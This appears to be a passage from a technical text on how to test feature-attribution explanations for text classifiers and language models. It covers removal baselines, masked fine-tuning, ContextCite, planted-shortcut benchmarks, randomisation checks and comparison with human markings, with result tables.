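To find which forms of removal disturb a model least, researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, then removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens in five ways and measured the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the tokens or replaced them with [MASK]. It fell up to 10.5 points further with zero vectors than with [MASK], and up to 4.7 points further with deletion than with blocked attention. Averaging over a language model's suggestions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Accuracy is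 an imperfect measure of how familiar the altered text is to the model, because a replacement that leaves clues about the missing word also keeps accuracy high. But zero vectors and [MASK] occupy the same positions, so the gap between them probably reflects how the model handles the two.

Their remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts. Every training batch contains each text twice, once complete and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, and both copies have the same label. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. It raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the forms of removal.

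It also changed the results of the tests. These are the scores for BERT on pairs of sentences, in percentage points of confidence:

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, training with gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, training with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
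| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| best of many random sets | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors, which looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction, had much better sufficiency than LIME under ordinary training but slightly worse sufficiency after training with gaps. The difference between LIME and integrated gradients shrank from 24 points to 6. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. That probably accounts for much of the change, but a classifier trained with gaps may also learn to use several clues where one used to be enough. Its comprehensiveness should then fall because it depends less on each clue.

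Optimising these measures can produce a poor explanation. For the last row of the table, the software tried random sets of words, using up to about 1,000 model runs, and kept the set with the best test result. This beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. A search method that Hase and colleagues designed did better still, and on one dataset it found words that made the model about 20 points more confident than the full text did. Such a set scores extremely well, but it explains the original prediction poorly because it leaves out the evidence that lowered the model's confidence.

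### Retraining after removal, and masked fine-tuning

An older solution is to remove the top-ranked words from the whole dataset and train a new model on what remains, as Pham and colleagues did when they compared deletion with BERT's suggestions. The new model is used to gaps, so a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, describe four problems with this:

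- Training a new model for every method and every share of removed words is expensive.
- The positions of the gaps can reveal the correct label. If an explanation always removed the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, the new model could classify every review from the gaps alone.
- Redundant words hide losses. If a method removes "superb" but leaves "wonderful", the new model can learn from "wonderful", and accuracy stays high even if the original model relied on "superb".
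- The test measures the new model instead of the one whose explanation is in question.

Recalculating the scores after each round of removal deals with the redundancy, because "wonderful" should then move up the ranking, but it doesn't help with the other three problems.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use masked fine-tuning to avoid the repeated training. They leave half of each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace that share of the tokens with the mask token. The trained classifier can then handle any amount of masking. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa trained this way lost no accuracy on unmasked texts, but it needed up to about twice as many passes through the data.

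The need for masked fine-tuning was clear at 100% masking, where only the length of the text is left. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse there than a rule that always picks the most common class, while models with masked fine-tuning at least matched that rule. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also compared the models' internal embeddings of masked test texts with those of masked validation texts. They found no sign that the test inputs were unfamiliar to models with masked fine-tuning, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. This doesn't prove that the inputs were familiar, because a statistical test like this can only detect unfamiliar ones.

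They then masked the highest-ranked tokens in steps, recalculating the scores each time, and measured the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On short film reviews, leave-one-out scored 51.6%, integrated gradients 31.8% and gradient times input −3.7%, which is worse than random. Ignoring the signs of the scores reduced integrated gradients to 13.7% and leave-one-out to 16.6%, because tokens that counted against the prediction were then ranked together with tokens that supported it.

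Leave-one-out had an advantage because it computes its scores by masking tokens, and the test also evaluates those scores by masking tokens. But this overlap matters less than it did in Pham and colleagues' comparison, because masking is the only form of removal this model was trained to handle.

### Does training change what the explanation is about?

Basu and Chakraborty object to F-Fidelity, an evaluation method that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing an explanation. They argue that an auditor needs to know whether the explanation is faithful to the model in use, but F-Fidelity shows whether it would be faithful if the model could handle altered inputs.

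The objection is right whenever someone fine-tunes a copy for the test and leaves the original in service. Hase and colleagues make a similar complaint about EVAL-X, which trains a separate model only for evaluation. The objection does not apply if developers put the fine-tuned model into service, as both Hase and colleagues and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar intend, because the explained model and the tested model are then the same. For a classifier that a company trains itself, the drawbacks of doing this are small enough to make it the best option.

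Someone auditing another company's model can't use masked fine-tuning. It is also harder to apply to generative models, because it builds on a model that has already learned to fill masked gaps. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest inserting mask tokens into the input of autoregressive models during training, or telling a chat model that "[REDACTED]" marks missing text, but they leave this to future work. MCal corrects the outputs instead of retraining the model, but it can remove real effects.

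Basu and Chakraborty prefer to leave the model unchanged and make the altered text more natural, but their infilling only partly does this. In their own example, the remaining text is "gorgeous a seductive an", which has the right length but barely reads as English. Their more useful recommendation is to test with at least two forms of removal and treat a disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

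### Predicting the effect of random removals

Removing the top-ranked units tests only the highest scores. *ContextCite* measures the drop in a response's log probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sources. For $k = 1$, no method can beat leave-one-out, because leave-one-out ranks sources by the drop that removing each one causes. Performing best at $k = 1$ is therefore no evidence that a method's remaining scores are good.

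The paper's second measure, the linear datamodeling score, uses random removals. The software draws random sets of sources $S_1, \dots, S_m$ to keep, deletes the others, and records the probability of the original response. For each set, it also adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The result is the Spearman correlation between the two lists:

$$\rho\Big(\big\{f(X_{S_1}), \dots, f(X_{S_m})\big\},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_1}\phi_i,\ \dots,\ \sum_{i \in S_m}\phi_i\Big\}\Big)$$

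Comparing summed scores with the actual targets can catch errors that removing the top-ranked sentences misses. Suppose three sentences add 4, 1 and 1 to the target, but a method scores them 4, 3 and 3. The ranking is correct, so the method passes every deletion test. But its scores predict a higher target from keeping the second and third sentences (3 + 3 = 6) than from keeping only the first (4). The actual targets are 2 for the second and third sentences and 4 for the first.

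Removing words together also reveals interactions. In the film review, leave-one-out gives "superb" and "wonderful" scores of 0, which predict the same target for all four combinations of keeping or removing each word. The actual target falls from 3 to 0 when both are removed, so the scores have no predictive value here. The Shapley values of 1.5 each predict a target of 3 with both words, 1.5 with one and 0 with neither. The actual values are 3, 3 and 0, and the rank correlation over the four combinations is 0.82.

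*ContextCite* computes its scores much as it tests them, by removing sentences. It deletes random sets of sentences and fits a linear formula to the log-odds of the response, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and fitting the formula took only 32 random removals. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each separately, so a linear formula worked well.

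The method learns from random deletions, so a test that also uses random deletions favours it over methods that make other comparisons. The test must at least use new sets of deletions, because a formula with 98 coefficients could fit 32 results perfectly and still fail to predict new ones.

The highest correlation a method can reach also depends on the text. Suppose one sentence alone determines the response and half the random sets contain it. The probabilities then form a high group and a low group, and the small differences within each group are noise. Scores that identify the sentence perfectly and give the others zero would reach a correlation of only about 0.87. A method's correlation should therefore be compared with those of other methods on the same texts rather than with 1.

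A rank correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every score doesn't change it. Madsen and colleagues, the developers of Steerling-8B, set a stricter standard. They call an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of removals to within a stated tolerance and if training prepared the model for those removals. The second condition leads them to reject perturbation methods in general, because they consider the baselines out-of-distribution. That rejection is too broad. Deletion can leave ordinary text, and even when it doesn't, deletion is the right test for someone who plans to shorten a prompt.

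The intended use should also determine how much text the test removes. If users will drop one or two sentences from a 40-sentence prompt, the test should remove random sets of one or two sentences. Removing half the prompt would test the scores on predictions that users don't need, using texts that the model is less likely to handle normally.

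## Testing a method where the right answer is known

A test that removes random sets of sentences favours attribution methods that also work by removing sentences. Researchers can avoid this by training a model to rely on a planted shortcut, a simple pattern of words that gives away the label but has nothing to do with the task. They then know in advance which words should get the highest scores.

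### How to plant a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a procedure for text classifiers. For film reviews it works like this:

1. Choose a shortcut. In the simplest one, the token #0 makes a review negative and #1 makes it positive. Neither token occurs in the original data, so no ordinary review contradicts the rule.
2. Copy some of the reviews, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and label the copy by the token, whatever the review says. Adding these copies makes the training data 20% larger.
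3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Run both models on new reviews that all contain the shortcut. The first model should get almost every label right and the second only half.
5. Score the tokens of these reviews with each attribution method.
6. Measure precision, which is the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted ones. If the shortcut has two tokens, count the top two.

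Step 4 establishes the right answer. Bastings and colleagues used BERT and an LSTM, an older network that reads a text one token at a time. The models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% of the labels right, while the ordinary models got 50%. So nothing else in these texts helped to predict the label, and the models trained with the shortcut must have relied on the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

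Two harder shortcuts involve pairs of tokens. In one, #0 or #1 decides the label only if another special token is also present. In the other, the label is negative if #0 comes before #1 and positive if #1 comes before #0. Some ordinary reviews also contain a single token from the pair and keep their original labels, which stops the model from relying on one token alone. A method that ranks one planted token first and the other fortieth gets a precision of 0.5, so Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens.

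### What the baseline did to integrated gradients

They ran the test on SST2, a set of short film reviews averaging 20 tokens, on IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. For BERT, with the logit as the target, the baseline had a large effect on the precision of integrated gradients. The first three columns of numbers are for the single-token shortcut:

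| Baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Wikipedia comments | Average over all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| [MASK] | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| padding | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Someone who tested only on SST2 would choose padding, which did worst on the other two datasets. In the IMDB reviews, the planted token had an average rank of 120 with padding and 1 with [MASK]. Padding may be less neutral in long inputs, as it was in Sinha Roy and Kundu's measurements, though those stopped at 100 tokens. With [MASK], using the probability instead of the logit as the target lowered precision to 0.48 on SST2, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.27 on the Wikipedia comments.

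With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. BERT's design suggests a reason. BERT normalises each token's embedding before the first layer, so multiplying all the embeddings by the same positive number $\alpha$ hardly changes the output. If the software scales the embeddings before that normalisation, then $f(\alpha X) = f(X)$, and differentiating both sides with respect to $X$ gives

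$$\nabla f(\alpha X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \nabla f(X)$$

The tokens then rank in the same order at every point on the line from zero to the text, and extra steps only multiply all the scores by a common factor. The output doesn't change along this line, which would also explain why logits and probabilities gave identical results with zeros but not with [MASK]. A completeness check would reveal the problem, since differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ instead shows that the scores add up to zero, however much the text's output differs from the baseline's.

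### Plain gradients and LIME

The best method for BERT was one of the simplest. It takes the gradient for each token's embedding and uses the length of that vector as the score:

$$\phi_i = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_{ik}}\right)^2}$$

Taking the length of the gradient needs no baseline. The method's precision was at least 0.96 in eight of the nine tests and 0.87 in the other. Averaging the numbers in the gradient instead lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative numbers cancelled out. Because the length is never negative, it can show that a token mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the target.

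The result also didn't hold for the LSTM, where gradient lengths usually found only one token of each pair, with a precision of 0.50 to 0.56. Gradient times input found the single planted token every time in the LSTM, but only 29% to 59% of the time in BERT.

For LIME, Bastings and colleagues compared three ways of removing words. With 3,000 altered texts per explanation, the average precision for BERT over the nine tests was 0.83 with the unknown-word token, 0.78 with [MASK] and 0.76 with deletion. They suggest that the unknown-word token did better than [MASK] because it appears during BERT's fine-tuning and [MASK] does not. But deletion was slightly ahead in all three IMDB tests, and for the LSTM it tied with the unknown-word token at 0.85. The number of altered texts could matter more than the way of removing words. On the Wikipedia comments, increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 raised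 BERT's precision for the single token from 0.67 to 0.98.

These numbers come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little. They are also early evidence, from two kinds of classifier that are much smaller than today's generative models. Still, they show that the same method can succeed or fail depending on its baseline, its target and the model.

### From planted tokens to natural cues

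Success with a simple planted cue doesn't guarantee success with a more complicated one. For the LSTM on IMDB, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.0 with a single token to 0.35 when the token mattered only if another was present. Natural cues are harder still, because a token like #1 has no other meaning and determines the label by itself, while a director's name may only make a positive review slightly more likely.

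In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) used ordinary words as the cue. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer classified more than 97% of new reviews correctly. Because the labels were random, it could only do this by using the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Attention weights, which people sometimes read as attribution scores, therefore largely failed to identify the only useful words.

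In such a test, each label needs its own cue word. If only the positive reviews contained one, the model could recognise negative reviews by its absence, and there would be no word to highlight in them.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used a more realistic cue and a generative model, GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify excerpts from film reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although these names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews, replacing the original actor's name with the "negative" one reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. The model had learned the cue but still used the rest of the review.

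Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores separated the planted name from random names. LIME did this better than integrated gradients. Their own method, which scores tokens by what selected attention heads take from them, did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. Switching off those heads reduced the average accuracy loss from misleading names from 30 points to 6, so the heads were responsible for much of the effect.

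They also looked at reviews without planted names. In one that ended with "Rating: 4/10", their method gave the "10" the highest score, while LIME and integrated gradients attributed hardly any of the prediction to the rating. They count this as a success because other researchers have found that sentiment classifiers rely on such ratings, but those findings don't show that this model relied on this rating. Changing "4/10" to "9/10" and rerunning the model would test that directly.

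Another approach uses natural sentences that differ only in known words. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The researchers trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the changed words carry information about the label, so they count as the correct explanation. Attribution scores matched those words better when the researchers also fine-tuned or retrained BERT's embeddings.

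A score on an unchanged word can have two causes. The attribution method may be wrong, or BERT may have learned to associate "heart" with women in its earlier training, in which case the score accurately reflects the model's bias. Wilming and colleagues deliberately measure agreement with the data instead of with the model's reasoning, and they say they don't expect any method to agree perfectly.

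Planted cues are probably most useful as a rehearsal. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers train a model to use a known feature, then check that their chosen method finds it before they explain the real model. The test should use the same kind of model, texts of similar length and a cue like the one the developer is worried about. Missing the planted cue is a good reason to drop the method for that purpose, but finding it is weaker evidence that the method works, because the real cue may be less obvious.

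### Preferences for certain positions and tokens

The known answer can also be that no position or type of token should stand out. In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (December 2025), Kamp, Bakker and Blok generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences at a time, with ten random seeds for each model. The models couldn't predict the labels better than chance, so over many sequences the highest attribution score should fall equally often on every position and every type of token.

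It did not. The table shows how far the top-scoring tokens were from an even spread, from 0 (even) to 1 (the maximum), averaged over the three datasets. Integrated gradients here uses the standard formula, which multiplies by the input.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain gradients | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
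| gradient times input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Plain gradients had the strongest preferences, although they were the best method for finding planted tokens in BERT. Both results can be true, because a strong cue may outweigh a preference that decides the ranking only when no word matters much to the model's output. If so, plain gradients are most likely to mislead in those cases.

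Kamp and colleagues go too far in concluding that these preferences come from the attribution methods and not from the models. Chance-level accuracy shows that the models learned nothing useful about the labels, but their outputs could still depend more on the first token than on the tenth, perhaps because of their earlier training. A faithful method would then favour the first token. The better evidence is that the methods disagreed about the same models, though this could be partly because they measure different quantities.

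Sufficiency and comprehensiveness didn't detect the preferences. Both scores were close to zero for every method on both models, because the outputs were already near chance and removing tokens hardly changed them.

In a second experiment, the models learned to recognise statements about cause and effect. Each text contained three sentences of the same class, and the test included all six orders of every trio, so the most important sentence should appear equally often in each position. BERT's explanations leaned towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. ModernBERT's were closer to even overall, with distances of 0.01 to 0.03 for texts without causal statements. These distances aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because there were three positions instead of 20. The check is easy to repeat on any model by shuffling sentences whose order doesn't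 matter and seeing whether their scores move with them.

### When the model already knows the answer

A generative model can draw on facts from its training as well as on the prompt. In an invented example, removing a passage lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.30, so the passage has a leave-one-out score of 1.10 in log probability. After a developer trains the model on the facts in the passage, removing it lowers the probability only from 0.97 to 0.95. The score falls to 0.02, although the passage supports the answer as well as before.

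In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested this in July 2026 on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each question came with six passages, three from texts used to fine-tune the models and three from texts held back. When the models answered without the passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, so both models had clearly learned the material.

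For each of four methods, ContextCite, TracLLM, TokenShapley and AttriBoT (a fast approximation of leave-one-out), they compared the rankings from before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between the two rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and the top ranks count most. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would average a little over 0.3, so the lowest scores were close to chance. Any fine-tuning would probably change the rankings somewhat, and repeating the experiment with unrelated training texts would show how much of the change came from the new knowledge.

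Trinh and colleagues also converted the scores into guesses about whether each passage came from the fine-tuning texts. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% by chance. However, a passage's origin doesn't show whether the model already knew its contents. Before fine-tuning, the two smaller models did much better without passages than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they may have known some of the held-back material too.

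A leave-one-out score measures how much a passage added for a particular model, so 0.02 is correct for a model whose output barely depends on the passage. Trinh and colleagues call the scores unfaithful because they hold that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model could answer without it. That standard is reasonable for identifying which passages support the answer, but leave-one-out scores don't measure support. A low score therefore doesn't show that a passage is irrelevant and can be dropped from a list of citations.

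Running the model once more without any of the passages helps to tell the cases apart. If the response is still almost as probable, low scores may mean that the model had already learned the answer in training. Attribution scores don't show whether a passage supports the answer, so someone has to compare the two texts to find out.

### Changing the model's weights

A randomisation check tests whether attribution scores change when random numbers replace some of a model's learned weights. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran this check on BERT and three similar models with four datasets. They also trained each model a second time from a different random start. Zafar and colleagues later used the same two tests to compare sentences with tokens as input features.

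They took the top-scoring quarter of the tokens from two models and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. These are the averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | Overlap with the retrained model | Overlap with the randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

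SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Only Kernel SHAP clearly distinguished a model with random weights from a properly trained one. For plain gradients, the randomised and retrained models' explanations were equally similar to the original model's.

The comparison is harsher on the gradient methods than it looks. The researchers randomised only the last layers of the first model, so the two models still processed the text in the same way until near the end. For the gradient methods, they also measured each token by the length of its vector, which discards the sign. If random weights turned scores of +3 and −1 into −3 and +1, the explanation would be reversed but the lengths would stay the same. Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by counting sign changes.

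*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes the same objection to earlier checks on image classifiers. It adds that a method can fail because of the task, even if its scores depend on the weights. Removal methods seem more likely to pass the check. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that they passed it reliably on image and tabular data, which fits the result for Kernel SHAP.

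Zafar, Donini and colleagues also found that, even for the randomised models, removing the top-ranked tokens changed the prediction sooner than removing random ones. They considered this a failure, but a model with random weights still responds to some tokens more than others, and a faithful method should find those tokens. A good deletion score therefore shows that the explanation fits the model, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything sensible.

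Passing a randomisation check proves little by itself. A program that used the model's weights only to generate random scores would pass, because its scores would change whenever the weights did. The check can detect methods whose output doesn't depend on the model, but finding planted tokens is a much harder test.

### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Many evaluations compare scores with words that people have marked as important. Sarpong and Commey point out that on ERASER, a benchmark built from such markings, methods that do well on removal tests often miss the marked words. The methods may be wrong, or the models may rely on different words than people do.

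An attribution method can agree with a person about which words matter and still be wrong about the classifier. Suppose a classifier has learned a planted shortcut, which is to label every review that contains #0 as negative. In the review "#0 a wonderful film", a person would mark "wonderful", so a comparison with the person's choice would favor a method that scored "wonderful" highest over one that correctly identified #0.

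Natural shortcuts such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier cause the same problem, so choosing the method that agrees best with people tends to select one that fails to reveal this kind of error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such agreement is evidence only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful.

Human markings are still useful once a method has passed other tests on a similar model. If the method then gives high scores to words that no person would mark, the developer has reason to suspect that the model is using a shortcut, and can remove or replace those words to see whether the prediction changes.
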